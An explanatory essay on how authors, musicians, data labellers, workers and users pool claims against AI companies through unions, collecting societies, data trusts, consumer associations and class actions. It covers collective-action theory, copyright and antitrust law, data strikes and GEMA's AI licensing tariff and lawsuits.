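# How people affected by AI bargain collectively with AI companies: collecting societies, unions, data trusts, consumer associations and class actions

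## Why most claims against AI companies are too small to press alone

Collective bargaining with AI companies means that people affected by AI combine their claims and press them through a single body, instead of each suing or negotiating alone. These companies include developers, which build AI models (programs that learn patterns from large quantities of text, images, sound or other data), and deployers, which use a model in a product or workplace. The organisation or procedure that represents the group is called an intermediary. Some kinds of intermediary, such as trade unions and songwriters' royalty societies, are much older than language models. An intermediary may ask for money or for behaviour terms, which are binding conditions on what an AI system does or how a company may use it.

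At least five groups have something to bargain about. Authors and musicians perhaps have the clearest legal claim, because copyright lets them sue over unauthorised copying. In July 2026 the novelist Scott Turow and the publishers Hachette, Cengage and Elsevier sued Google on behalf of copyright owners, alleging that it copied millions of books and journal articles without permission to train its Gemini models (Levine, 2026, *Publishers & Authors Sue Google Over Gemini AI Training*). A musician who finds her recordings in a training set has the same kind of complaint, but usually no large publisher to sue alongside her.

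Data labellers sort, tag and check the material from which models learn. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes underpaid Kenyan workers who do this for AI training, content moderation and sex chatbots, and who have formed a Data Labelers Association. Workers in the United States have similar complaints. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union, lists low wages, unpaid training time and loss of access to work.

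Workers whom AI manages or displaces can also struggle to press claims alone. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that a fairly small group of providers can standardise how employers measure performance and how automated recommendations feed into scheduling, promotion and dismissal. A worker who wants to contest a dismissal may find that the necessary data, model documentation and technical expertise are spread across several layers of contracts. Displacement can be even harder to contest. When German manufacturers introduced industrial robots, they adjusted partly by hiring fewer young people, and people who were never hired have no employer to complain to.

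Users care what happens to the things they type. Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, went bankrupt in October 2026 and put its users' private chats up for auction. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. In some of the chats, users discussed self-harm and eating disorders with "therapist" characters. Forty-two attorneys general objected. In early December the company announced a winning bid of over $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval, and said the buyer would not receive under-18s' data.

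Finally, some affected people never use the product. A job applicant whom a recruitment system ranks low has no contract with the developer and may not know who the developer is. Residents near data centres are even further removed from the product, because their complaint is about the buildings it runs in. Marciniak cites Santiago in Chile, where data centres compete with other uses for scarce water and an environmental court required one project's assessment to consider climate effects.

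### The arithmetic of a single claim

Most of these people do nothing, and for many of them that is the sensible choice. Someone who thinks only about money will sue if

p × v > c

where p is the chance of winning, v is the value of the claim if it wins, and c is the cost of pressing it. Take an author with a claim worth $3,000, an even chance of winning, and legal costs of $50,000. The claim has an expected value of 0.5 × $3,000 = $1,500, so suing loses her $48,500 on average. A stronger case would not rescue her: even if she were certain to win, she would spend $50,000 to collect $3,000. At even odds the claim would have to be worth more than $100,000 before a lawsuit made sense.

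If 480,000 people hold the same claim and press it together, the expected value is 480,000 × 0.5 × $3,000 = $720 million. The costs also rise, perhaps to $30 million, but that is $62.50 a claim. At that total cost, the group would break even with 20,000 claims. These figures are illustrative, but the $3,000 value per claim and the number of claims are close to those in the settlement that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reached with authors over pirated books.

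The saving comes from answering a shared question once. Whether a developer copied a library of books, and whether the law allowed it, has the same answer for nearly every author in the library. Pooling dismissals saves less because each has its own facts. Pooling also carries a risk that the sum doesn't show. A pooled claim tends to win or lose as a whole, so in half of all cases 480,000 people get nothing.

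All three terms can be worse in practice than the example suggests. The cost c includes more than legal fees. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, reports from the launch of Data Workers United, a new international network, that data labellers often work under non-disclosure clauses that forbid them to talk about the job. A labeller who complains may also fear losing access to work. The chance p is hard to estimate for someone who cannot inspect the system that harmed her. And v can be tiny. The winning bid for Character.AI works out at roughly $1.50 per US account. That price is a poor measure of what a teenager's confidences are worth to the teenager, but it gives some idea of how little money may be at stake.

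Asking an AI company for payment instead of suing does not help much either. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) starts from the old economic result that the price of information falls towards zero in a competitive market because copying it costs almost nothing. Companies then gather valuable data through billions of exchanges in which people give data for a service. Each exchange looks trivial to the person making it, and no single refusal matters to the company.

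### Repeat players and free riders

The companies also have an advantage that does not depend on the size of the claim. In *Why the ‘Haves’ Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter divided litigants into one-shotters, who go to court once or rarely, and repeat players, who fight many similar cases. An accident victim is a one-shotter and her insurer is a repeat player. Galanter listed several advantages that repeat players have. They write the standard contract in advance. They have specialists on hand, so each new case costs them little to start. They have a reputation to protect, which makes their threats believable. They can risk losing some cases because they care about their average result over many, whereas a one-shotter has to worry about losing her only case.

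A company that expects many similar lawsuits also has reason to settle the ones that might set a bad precedent for it and fight the ones that might set a good one. A claimant with $3,000 at stake and no plans to return to court will generally accept a settlement, because she gains nothing from a ruling that helps later claimants. If enough claimants do this, precedent will come to favour the company. Galanter offered all this as conjecture, without measurements. He also recognised that a one-time claimant with the means to do damage and no future dealings to protect can be a frightening opponent, but few people with small claims against an AI developer have those means.

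Galanter's most ambitious remedy was to organise one-shotters so that they could act as repeat players. But if pooling turns a $48,500 loss into a $720 million asset, why don't people pool their claims on their own?

The standard explanation comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who concluded in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a large group of rational, self-interested people will not act on their common interest, even when they all agree on what it is. Suppose a million users would together gain $10 million if a developer adopted a stricter privacy rule. Each would gain $10, whether or not she had helped to win the rule. If helping costs her $20 in time and dues, she loses by joining in, and her contribution makes almost no difference to the outcome. Everyone else can reason the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* calls a person who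 takes the benefit without sharing the cost a free rider.

Small groups can escape the free-rider problem, because each member's share of the gain is large enough to justify some effort and members notice when one of them stops contributing. This favours the companies, since there are few leading AI developers and many people affected by them. It also helps explain which of those people act first. Olson observed that the member with the most at stake often pays for the whole group, and the three large publishers suing Google on behalf of copyright owners fit that description fairly well.

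Olson saw two remedies for large groups. One is compulsion, as when a workplace makes union membership a condition of employment. The other is a selective benefit, which only contributors receive. His later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), gives the example of doctors' and lawyers' associations, which offer members insurance, referrals and professional journals. It also notes that the unemployed, who have no workplace to picket and no job that could require membership, are not organised anywhere, and that no major country has most of its consumers in an organisation that works mainly for them.

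Olson's logic suggests that, other things being equal, affected people will organise more readily for payment than for terms on how an AI behaves. A settlement fund can pay only those who file a claim, which gives people a private reason to take part. A safer chatbot is safer for everyone who uses it, whether or not they helped to win the change.

A serious objection to this argument is that people cooperate far more than Olson's theory predicts. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, assembled the evidence in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* (2000). Much of it comes from a laboratory game in which each player receives a sum and decides how much to put into a common pot. For every 10 units a player puts in, each member of the group, including the giver, gets back 5. In a group of ten, 10 units produce 50, so the group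 as a whole does best if everyone gives everything. But the giver loses 5 of every 10 units, so a purely selfish player gives nothing.

In fact, players put in between 40 and 60 per cent of their money when they played once, or in the first of several rounds. Contributions then fell, and in the announced final round over 70 per cent of players typically gave nothing. Talking face to face kept cooperation going, and players who could do so contributed much more even though nothing enforced their promises. Punishment also helped, and many players would spend their own money to punish those who held back. Ostrom inferred that a good share of people are conditional cooperators, willing to contribute as long as enough others do. Outside the laboratory, she found fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had run for generations. These had clear rules about who belonged, rules that the users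 helped to write, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small.

This evidence refutes the strong claim that nobody contributes, but it is much weaker evidence that 21 million strangers with chatbot accounts will organise. Promises that players sent through a computer terminal worked far less well than promises made in person, and in the evolutionary models that Ostrom drew on, cooperators die out in a large population where nobody can tell who is trustworthy. Dachwitz's examples fit Ostrom's account better than a mass of users would. They include works councils (elected staff bodies) at TikTok and at two outsourcing firms in Germany, strikes by content moderators in Spain, and the labellers' association in Kenya. These people share an employer or a trade and can find one another. Even so, the new network meant to connect them runs on philanthropic money, so an outsider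 is paying the cost that Olson thought members would shirk.

### Five institutions that pool claims

When people cannot organise on their own, an institution has to organise them. Galanter discussed several such institutions in 1974, including unions, performing-rights societies and class actions. The five that matter most for AI are collecting societies, unions, data trusts, consumer associations and class actions.

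A collecting society licenses the copyrights of many owners together and pays them royalties. Some countries also allow an extended collective licence, which covers owners who never joined, though they can usually opt out.

A union represents workers in bargaining with their employer over pay and working conditions. The employer is usually the deployer of an AI system, though data labellers may work for the developer or one of its contractors.

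In a data trust, trustees manage people's data, or their rights over it, and have a duty to act in those people's interest. They can grant or refuse a developer access. Vincent and colleagues propose that such bodies negotiate limits on later uses as well as payment.

Consumer associations advise consumers and lobby for them. In the European Union, an officially approved association can also bring a representative action, a lawsuit on behalf of consumers, who don't have to run the case themselves.

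In a class action, a few named plaintiffs and their lawyers sue for a whole group, and the result binds everyone in it. This avoids most of the work of organising, but the group often exists only as a legal category, and on its side the law firm is the one with experience from repeated cases.

Public officials press claims too, as the attorneys general did over Character.AI. Galanter considered this a weak form of organisation, because officials have more cases than they have the resources to pursue and tend to wait for complaints.

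An intermediary needs a mandate, the authority to act for others, and it can get one in three ways. People may join (opt-in), which shows real consent but leaves Olson's free-rider problem unsolved. The law may include them unless they leave (opt-out), which is how American class actions for damages usually cover people who have never heard of the case. Or a statute may grant the authority directly, as when a union that wins a majority vote in an American workplace also represents the workers who voted against it. Opt-out and statutory mandates solve the free-rider problem because they don't depend on people making the effort to join. But they also make a member's silence weak evidence of consent, since she may be content or may not know that somebody is bargaining in her name.

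The first question about any intermediary is who gave it its mandate, and by which route. The second is what leverage it has, meaning what the company stands to lose if there is no agreement. Pooling claims achieves little if the company can safely ignore them. The two sides also need a way to agree on a price when no ordinary market exists for, say, one novel's contribution to a model. Competition law can get in the way, since sellers who agree on a price may look like a cartel, and Vincent and colleagues want regulators to state that this sort of bargaining is lawful. Once money arrives, someone has to divide it between famous and obscure authors, or between members and the lawyers who acted for them.

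It also matters who controls the intermediary. Galanter noted that the gap between repeat players and one-shotters can reopen inside an organisation, between its officials and its ordinary members. Ostrom cites a study of 48 irrigation systems in India, which found that canals were in worse repair where farmers believed a local elite had made the rules. Where farmers said most of them had shaped the rules, they thought better of the rules and trusted their neighbours more to follow them.

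## What gives a group leverage over an AI company

Bargaining power depends on what each side loses if the talks fail. Suppose a developer expects a publisher's books to add $10 million to the value of its next model, and using other books instead would add $7 million after costs. Without a deal the developer would be $3 million worse off, so that is the most it will pay. If the publisher expects to lose $1 million in sales to people who ask the chatbot instead of buying a book, it will accept no less than that. The price will fall between the two, probably nearer to $1 million if the publisher needs cash soon and the developer can wait.

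A group can increase the company's loss in four ways. Its members can withhold data or labour. They can ask a court for an injunction ordering the company to stop using their work. They can sue for damages. Or they can stop buying its products and try to damage its reputation.

These threats don't simply add up, because the company will choose the cheapest option. If the developer can replace the books at a loss of $3 million, a lawsuit over future copying that would cost it $12 million doesn't raise the price it will pay, since it will drop the books instead. Expected damages for past copying do raise the price, because switching to other books doesn't undo that copying. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, for example, concerned copies it had already made.

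Damages also grow with the size of the group. The US Copyright Act allows between $750 and $30,000 for each work that its owner registered in time, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 480,000 works, the total would be between $360 million and $72 billion. A 2 per cent chance of the highest figure has an expected cost of $1.44 billion, so even a fairly weak case can be a serious threat to a company if enough people join it.

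The threat of an injunction can let copyright owners demand more than their work is worth. If a hundred songs add $1 million to a model's value but removing them would cost $50 million in retraining, their owners can ask for far more than $1 million. US courts have limited this threat. Since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a Supreme Court patent ruling that lower courts have also applied to copyright, a claimant who wins a case must also show, among other things, that money would be inadequate compensation to get an injunction.

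Customers can put pressure on an AI company without a legal claim by cancelling their subscriptions. If 100,000 subscribers who pay $20 a month cancel, the company loses $24 million a year. But each cancellation costs the company the same $240 a year however many others cancel, so leaving together adds little beyond publicity, and the free-rider problem applies in full.

### Consent or compensation

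*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), by the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, draws the distinction that matters most for the legal threats. Under a property rule, anyone who wants what you own must get your consent, at a price you accept. Under a liability rule, they may take it without asking if they pay a price that a court or another public body sets.

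Calabresi and Melamed gave a reason to use liability rules when there are many owners. They imagined a town that wants to build a park on land divided among a thousand owners. Each owner may hold out for a larger share, and the sale can collapse even if the park is worth more than the land. A training set with millions of owners poses the same problem on a larger scale. Under a liability rule, however, whoever sets the price may set it too low. The group also loses the power to refuse that it would have under a property rule, and can only argue about the price and try to collect it.

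American copyright normally works as a property rule, but fair use is an exception that requires neither consent nor payment. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied and the effect on its market. They are more likely to accept a "transformative" use, meaning one with a new purpose. If training is fair use, copyright owners have no claim over the training itself, though they may still have one over how the developer got its copies.

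Two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies on training in June 2025, but they disagreed about market harm. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains that he analysed Anthropic's library of pirated copies separately and did not excuse it. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria found Meta's use of thirteen authors' books highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) notes that the record contained no evidence of it.

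Alsup had compared the authors' fear of competing AI-written books to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce competing authors. Chhabria rejected the comparison. He thought a flood of AI-written books could defeat a fair use defence, and that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. His ruling gives authors a reason to pool their resources, because few could pay for a study of how AI-written books affect sales.

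The first ruling from a US appeals court came in September 2026. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had trained a legal search engine on about 25,000 memos, whose drafters had used thousands of headnotes (short summaries of points of law) from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. Writing for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use was not fair, because ROSS aimed to compete directly and used them for a very similar purpose. ROSS's system only returned passages from existing court opinions, and she stressed that it was not generative, so a court could still reach a different result on chatbots.

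Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that ROSS had shut its platform five years earlier, in 2021, citing the cost of the litigation. The expense of defending the case therefore closed the platform well before any court had ruled on fair use. Few groups of authors could force a leading developer to close in this way.

The courts also have to decide whether a lost training licence counts as market harm. Bibas (2025) counted harm to a potential market for AI training data in the trial court's decision in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*. The California judges refused to count lost licence fees, partly because the argument is circular, since owners lose a fee only if the law already entitles them to one. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues in the pending New York litigation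 against OpenAI that this market already exists, and cites deals such as the one between *The New York Times* and Amazon. If judges accept this argument, each licence a group signs will strengthen the claims of groups that negotiate later.

The question was still open in November 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). Another possible route to liability narrowed when the Ninth Circuit rejected a broad reading of section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts the removal of copyright information such as an author's name, according to *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026). For now, American groups are bargaining over a risk of liability, and a bad precedent could hurt either side.

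The European Union's 2019 copyright directive gives owners some control over text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Companies can mine, without paying, any work they can lawfully access, unless its owner has reserved the rights, in which case they need the owner's permission. For works online, the reservation has to be machine-readable. Research organisations can mine these works for scientific research even if the owner objects. The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations. Courts in Munich have begun to examine how far the mining exception extends.

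### Why one exit hardly matters

A right to refuse the use of your work gives you little leverage if the AI company can do almost as well without it. Training data usually has diminishing returns, meaning that each addition improves the model less than the one before. To see how this affects bargaining, suppose that n people each contribute one equally useful work and the resulting model's value is √n. With 10,000 contributors, the value is 100.

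If one of the 10,000 people leaves, the value falls from 100 to √9,999, a loss of about 0.005. The developer would pay her no more than that to stay, and it can make the same calculation for everyone else. For 9,000 people, these separate losses add up to 45. But if all 9,000 leave together, the value falls to √1,000, or about 31.6, and the developer loses 68.4. By agreeing to leave together, they can threaten a loss 23.4 larger than the sum of their individual threats.

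When contributors bargain separately, the developer negotiates with each one on the assumption that the others will stay. It would lose very little from the first departure and more from later ones, because less data would remain. If all 10,000 contributors bargained separately, they could get at most 50 in total, half of what the model is worth.

The square root is only an illustration, and returns may diminish faster. If the value grew with n to the power of 0.1, again scaled to start at 100, the losses from 9,000 separate exits would add up to only 9, while a joint exit would remove 20.6. The coalition would have less leverage than in the square-root case, but coordination would matter more because it would more than double the threatened loss.

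The developer loses less if it can buy substitutes. Suppose 4,000 equally useful works are available elsewhere for a total price of 25. While the developer has all 10,000 contributors, it won't buy the works, because they would add only 18.3 to the value. After the walkout they would add 39.1, so it buys them. This brings the value to 70.7, or 45.7 after subtracting the price, so the developer loses 54.3 from the walkout instead of 68.4.

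Synthetic data, which AI systems generate, can weaken or strengthen a group's leverage. If the developer can make the equivalent of 4,000 works at almost no cost and without the contributors, it is already using them, and it loses 47.6 from the walkout. If it can make only 0.4 units of synthetic material for each human original it has, the same walkout also removes most of the synthetic data, and the developer loses 80.9. A group therefore has more leverage when nobody can imitate its work without access to the originals.

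The biggest weakness in a group's threat to withhold its work is that the developer already holds copies of older work. Suppose the developer has 10,000 works and expects another 1,000 next year, and the value of the collection is the square root of the number of works. If the group withholds 90 per cent of the new works, the value next year is 100.5 instead of 104.9, a loss of only 4.4. This is probably less of a problem for groups whose material goes out of date quickly, such as news publishers, than for novelists. A court could also restore some of the leverage by ordering the developer to destroy its copies, though deleting a file doesn't remove what a trained model has already learned from it.

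### Data strikes and the value of a contribution

Researchers first tested this kind of walkout on recommenders, simpler systems that predict what people will like. In *Data Strikes* (2019), Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated users withholding their film ratings and found that such strikes could be effective and could strengthen an ordinary boycott. This finding doesn't apply to language models, because a recommender needs your ratings to predict your taste, while a chatbot can answer your question without having seen your data.

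Vincent and Hecht later studied what happens when users give their data to a competitor. In the √n example, a rival that starts with no data and receives the work of 2,000 people, a fifth of the contributors, reaches a value of 44.7, nearly half that of the larger company. Because returns diminish, contributors help a company with very little data more than they hurt a company with plenty by leaving it. The rival still needs computing power and engineers, which the formula leaves out.

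To bargain well, a group needs some estimate of what its data is worth. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou's *Data Shapley* (2019) adapted a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain. The method adds contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each person adds when her turn comes. Her Shapley value is the average of those amounts. In the √n example all contributors are alike, so each gets 100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.01, twice the value that would be lost if only she left.

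An exact calculation requires measuring the model's value for every possible combination of contributors. With only 20 contributors there are more than a million combinations, and each could require another training run, so Ghorbani and Zou used approximations. The method also credits the entire gain to the data and none to the developer's computers and staff.

A related problem is attribution, which means working out which works contributed to a particular answer. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, list several methods, including influence functions, which estimate how a model's output depends on particular training examples, and measures of similarity between texts. They call the problem "still largely unsolved". Outsiders can't start without knowing what is in the training data, which commercial developers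 generally don't disclose. Attribution is easier when a system looks up documents while it answers, because it can list them.

How much it matters to trace individual works depends on what the group wants. Wührl and colleagues point out that a blanket licence can satisfy some financial interests without tracing, while a writer who wants to build a reputation needs the chatbot's answer to credit her. They also found that creators' interests conflict, since the same person may want payment for her own work and free use of other people's through a chatbot. The effect of a coalition withholding its data is easier to measure than one person's contribution to a model. In principle the developer can train once without the coalition's data and compare the results. But only the developer can easily run that test on its best models, and it has no reason to share a result that would strengthen the coalition's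 position.

*GenAI vs. Human Creators* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2025) models how a union of creators would affect a platform that buys content and also generates its own with AI. The AI's output depends on human work, with diminishing returns. Creators know their own production costs, but the platform doesn't, so a union, modelled as a single seller of every type of content, can misstate several costs at once. The platform's revenue is never higher with a union than without one, and is generally lower.

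If the platform aims to maximise social welfare, which in the model means meeting demand at the lowest production cost, the union moves money from the platform to the creators but leaves welfare unchanged. A data broker leads to lower revenue and welfare than when a welfare-maximising platform deals with creators directly, because the broker promises the platform a fixed amount of content before it knows creators' costs. The broker also makes no profit in the model.

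These are mathematical results with simulated data, so they are weak evidence of how large the effects would be in a real market. The union's strength in the model also comes mainly from private information about costs. Real creators might gain more if they can credibly threaten to walk out, or less if the developer already has their work.

### The case for bargaining over information

Vincent and colleagues make the broadest case for creators to bargain collectively with AI companies. They argue that because competition pushes the price of information towards zero, the people who produce it have always depended on something that limits competition. Examples include copyright, secrecy, public funding, monopoly, and the difficulty of extracting insights from complicated material.

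Their next premise is that AI weakens some of these protections. A model can extract facts and methods from a book without reproducing the passages that copyright protects. If that becomes easy for everyone, the advantage goes to whoever has the capital to act on the information. Producers then earn less, so they keep more of their work secret or produce less. In the extreme case, which Vincent and colleagues call a "capital singularity", very few owners hold the wealth and information.

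Some evidence suggests that the supply of public information can shrink. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich, 2024) describes a "paradox of reuse", in which a search service that answers questions directly stops sending visitors to the sites that supplied the answers. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release. That fall is relative to comparable sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited. These results are early, and many of the questions no longer posted may have been ones a chatbot could answer well.

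The last step in Vincent and colleagues' argument is to rule out other remedies. They doubt that regulation will be enough, because AI companies have political influence and national rules leave gaps. They also doubt that openly available models will spread power widely, since the best closed models may stay ahead and using any model profitably takes capital. They conclude that trusted representatives should control large pools of information and bargain over its use.

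I find the early premises more convincing than the conclusion.

Even if producers need some protection from competition, their representatives may have nothing to threaten AI companies with. Prewitt, one of the three co-authors, wrote in an earlier essay, *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy* (2025), that specialised data is unlikely to be critical to the best general models. He thought intermediaries would need unique data, much of which nobody has collected yet, such as detailed medical records, and could use it to build smaller models that compete in one field. He also thought they would sometimes have to override individual members, as unions do.

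Higher prices for data could also concentrate the AI market further. A developer with billions in revenue can pay for licences that a start-up can't, so a successful coalition might protect the companies it set out to restrain. As a partial remedy, Vincent and colleagues propose letting most developers use pooled data for free and charging only the market leaders. That might work, but the coalition would have to give up income from other developers and prevent the leaders from getting the same data indirectly.

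### When a joint refusal is a cartel

A coalition of authors gains extra leverage when its members agree to refuse licences together, but in the United States that agreement may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat independent sellers as a cartel if they jointly refuse to sell until they get a higher price. An author may decide on her own to refuse a licence, but she takes a legal risk if she agrees with other authors that they will all refuse.

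A sympathetic cause is no defence against a charge of price-fixing. In 1983 about a hundred self-employed lawyers in Washington, DC, who represented poor defendants, refused new cases until the city raised their fees, which it soon did. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal price-fixing, even if the old fees had been too low.

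US antitrust law has an exemption for employees. The Clayton Act of 1914 declares that human labour is not an article of commerce, and together with the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 it protects workers who organise and strike over pay and conditions. Courts have also protected the agreements that unions reach with employers. But in 1942 the Supreme Court ruled that a dispute between fishermen and a cannery was not a labour dispute, because the fishermen were independent sellers arguing over the price of fish.

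Self-employed people can sometimes qualify for the exemption. In 2022 the First Circuit applied it to jockeys in Puerto Rico who had refused to race in a dispute over pay, even though they were independent contractors. The court asked whether the jockeys were seeking payment for their labour or for a product. On that reasoning, a freelance data labeller has a fairly good case, while a novelist who licenses a finished book seems closer to the fishermen, because the book is a product.

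Creators can still sell together in some circumstances. In *BMI v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that music societies' blanket licences were not automatically illegal, partly because no single songwriter could offer access to the whole catalogue. Songwriters could also still license their own songs, which makes the arrangement easier to defend but weakens any threat to withhold the whole catalogue.

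European competition law has similar limits, but the European Commission's 2022 guidelines give self-employed people who work alone more room to bargain over working conditions, especially with large companies. The guidelines concern personal labour, so it is less clear how much they help an author who wants to license books she wrote years ago.

A safe harbour would remove some of this risk by defining in advance what groups may do. The official statement that Vincent and colleagues want from the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice would make prosecution less likely, but it wouldn't bind the courts. An AI company could still sue the group for three times the company's losses. Legislation would offer firmer protection. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which a Senate committee approved in 2022 but Congress did not pass, would have let news publishers negotiate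 jointly with large platforms and withhold their content together.

Deciding who should qualify is difficult. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that collective action can produce a "labor cartel" that harms markets, and their NeurIPS abstract limits the proposal to small and medium-sized producers. The 2022 bill likewise excluded the largest newspapers. Leaving out the biggest owners makes abuse less likely, but it also removes the members whose refusal would hurt an AI company most.

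## Collecting societies

Copyright owners who want to sell licences together without breaking competition law usually do it through a collecting society. France's SACEM, the oldest of the large societies, dates from 1851. It grew out of a dispute in which a composer refused to pay his bill at a Paris café because the café was playing his music without paying him. Many of today's largest societies, including GEMA in Germany, STIM in Sweden, Koda in Denmark and SOCAN in Canada, represent songwriters.

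A songwriter joins by signing a contract that transfers certain rights in her songs to the society, usually including songs she hasn't written yet. In much of Europe the transfer is exclusive, so she can no longer license those rights herself. The society publishes a tariff, a price list for each kind of use. A radio station, bar or streaming service buys a blanket licence, which covers the society's whole catalogue for one fee. The society can sue a business that uses the music without a licence. Licensees report what they played, or the society estimates it from samples. The society deducts its costs and pays the rest to songwriters and their publishers, roughly in proportion to use.

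GEMA has more than 100,000 members. If 20 AI companies each wanted to use all of their songs, separate deals would take more than 2 million negotiations. Through GEMA, the companies need only 20 licences, because the members already have contracts with it. GEMA also represents over two million copyright owners worldwide, so a developer that pays it can be fairly confident that its licence covers most well-known songs.

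A society can also have legal powers that its members lack. GEMA's general counsel, Kai Welp, described two in a March 2026 talk, *Lizenzierung für KI-Audionutzungen von Werken*. German courts presume that GEMA holds the rights in whatever music a business uses, so the business has to prove otherwise. If GEMA's claims against one infringer belong in different courts, it can bring them all in one of those courts. The second power became important when GEMA sued an American company.

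### Why the law regulates the price

A complete catalogue makes a blanket licence useful, but it also makes the society close to a monopoly, because a bar can't buy the same songs from anyone else. The European Union's Directive 2014/26 on collective rights management therefore requires societies to negotiate in good faith, license on objective, non-discriminatory terms, and set tariffs that are reasonable in relation to the economic value of the use. The directive also lets members withdraw their rights with no more than six months' notice, and it normally requires the society to pay them within nine months of the end of the financial year in which it collected the money.

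German law requires GEMA, a music collecting society, to license anyone who asks, on reasonable terms. If they disagree about the price, the user can pay the part it accepts, deposit the rest, and start using the music. An arbitration board at the German Patent and Trade Mark Office, and then the courts, can settle the amount later. Britain has a Copyright Tribunal for such disputes, and Canada has a Copyright Board. In the United States, federal judges set the price when a licensee can't agree with the societies ASCAP or BMI.

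These rules give GEMA something between a property rule and a liability rule. GEMA can ask for an injunction against a company that ignores it, but once a company applies for a licence, GEMA can mostly only argue about the price. It can therefore use the threat of an injunction to get a developer to negotiate, but not to get much more than an arbitrator would consider reasonable. The duty to license also makes GEMA a poor representative for a songwriter who wants no AI company to use her songs at any price. GEMA says it wants to license AI uses, not prevent them.

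### GEMA's mandate and its tariff

GEMA's campaign began in May 2022, before ChatGPT was released, when its members' assembly amended the standard membership contract to let GEMA reserve members' rights under the EU's exception for text and data mining. GEMA then declared this opt-out for its members, so 100,000 people did not each have to do it themselves. Members had also transferred to GEMA their rights in kinds of use not yet known, and GEMA argues that this covers generative AI.

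In September 2024 it published what it calls the first licensing model for generative AI from any collecting society. GEMA's *Two components* sets out the terms. A provider of generative AI pays 30 per cent of the net income that its model or system generates, including subscription fees. If there is little or no income, it owes a minimum royalty that depends on how much output it produces. The royalty is therefore roughly

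royalty = the larger of 0.3 × R and m × N

where R is net income, N is the number of songs the service generates, and m is a minimum rate per song.

Suppose a music generator has 200,000 subscribers in Germany who each pay €10 a month before tax, and the licence covers only its German income. R is 200,000 × €10 × 12 = €24 million, so the royalty is 30 per cent of that, or €7.2 million. If GEMA keeps 15 per cent for its costs, songwriters and publishers receive €6.12 million. If the service spends €23 million on computing and staff, the royalty turns a €1 million profit into a €6.2 million loss, because the tariff takes a share of income and ignores most costs. A free service that generates 50 million songs would owe €500,000 if m were one cent per song. The 15 per cent and the one cent are illustrative.

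The tariff's other component covers later uses of the AI-generated songs, for example when a shop plays them as background music or someone uploads them to a streaming platform. GEMA wants rights holders to receive at least as much from these uses as they would from music that people wrote. The licence applies to any provider operating in the German market, wherever it trained its model.

GEMA justifies the price by arguing that generative AI is among the most intensive uses of music, and that its output competes with the songs it learned from. Still, 30 per cent looks more like an opening bid than a price a developer could pay to everyone with a similar claim. GEMA licenses compositions and lyrics, and the owners of recordings will want to be paid too. On streaming services, compositions typically earn around 15 per cent of revenue and recordings more than 50. If recording owners asked for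 the same ratio to compositions here, the two groups together would take more than the service's whole income. The tariff fits a general chatbot even less well, since novelists, news publishers and photographers could each ask for 30 per cent of the same subscription.

### The rulings against OpenAI and Suno

GEMA sued OpenAI in November 2024 over the lyrics of nine German songs, and in January 2025 it sued Suno, an American company whose system generates songs from written prompts. Suno had not responded to repeated requests to take a licence, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*.

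The Munich Regional Court decided the OpenAI case on 11 November 2025. GEMA had shown that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the model contained the lyrics in a form that users could retrieve, and that this "memorisation" was copying, which the mining exception didn't cover. It ordered OpenAI to stop, to disclose how it had used the lyrics, and to pay damages. GEMA complained in its statement that day, *Europe's first landmark ruling on AI*, that OpenAI had been generally unwilling to accept any licensing model. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

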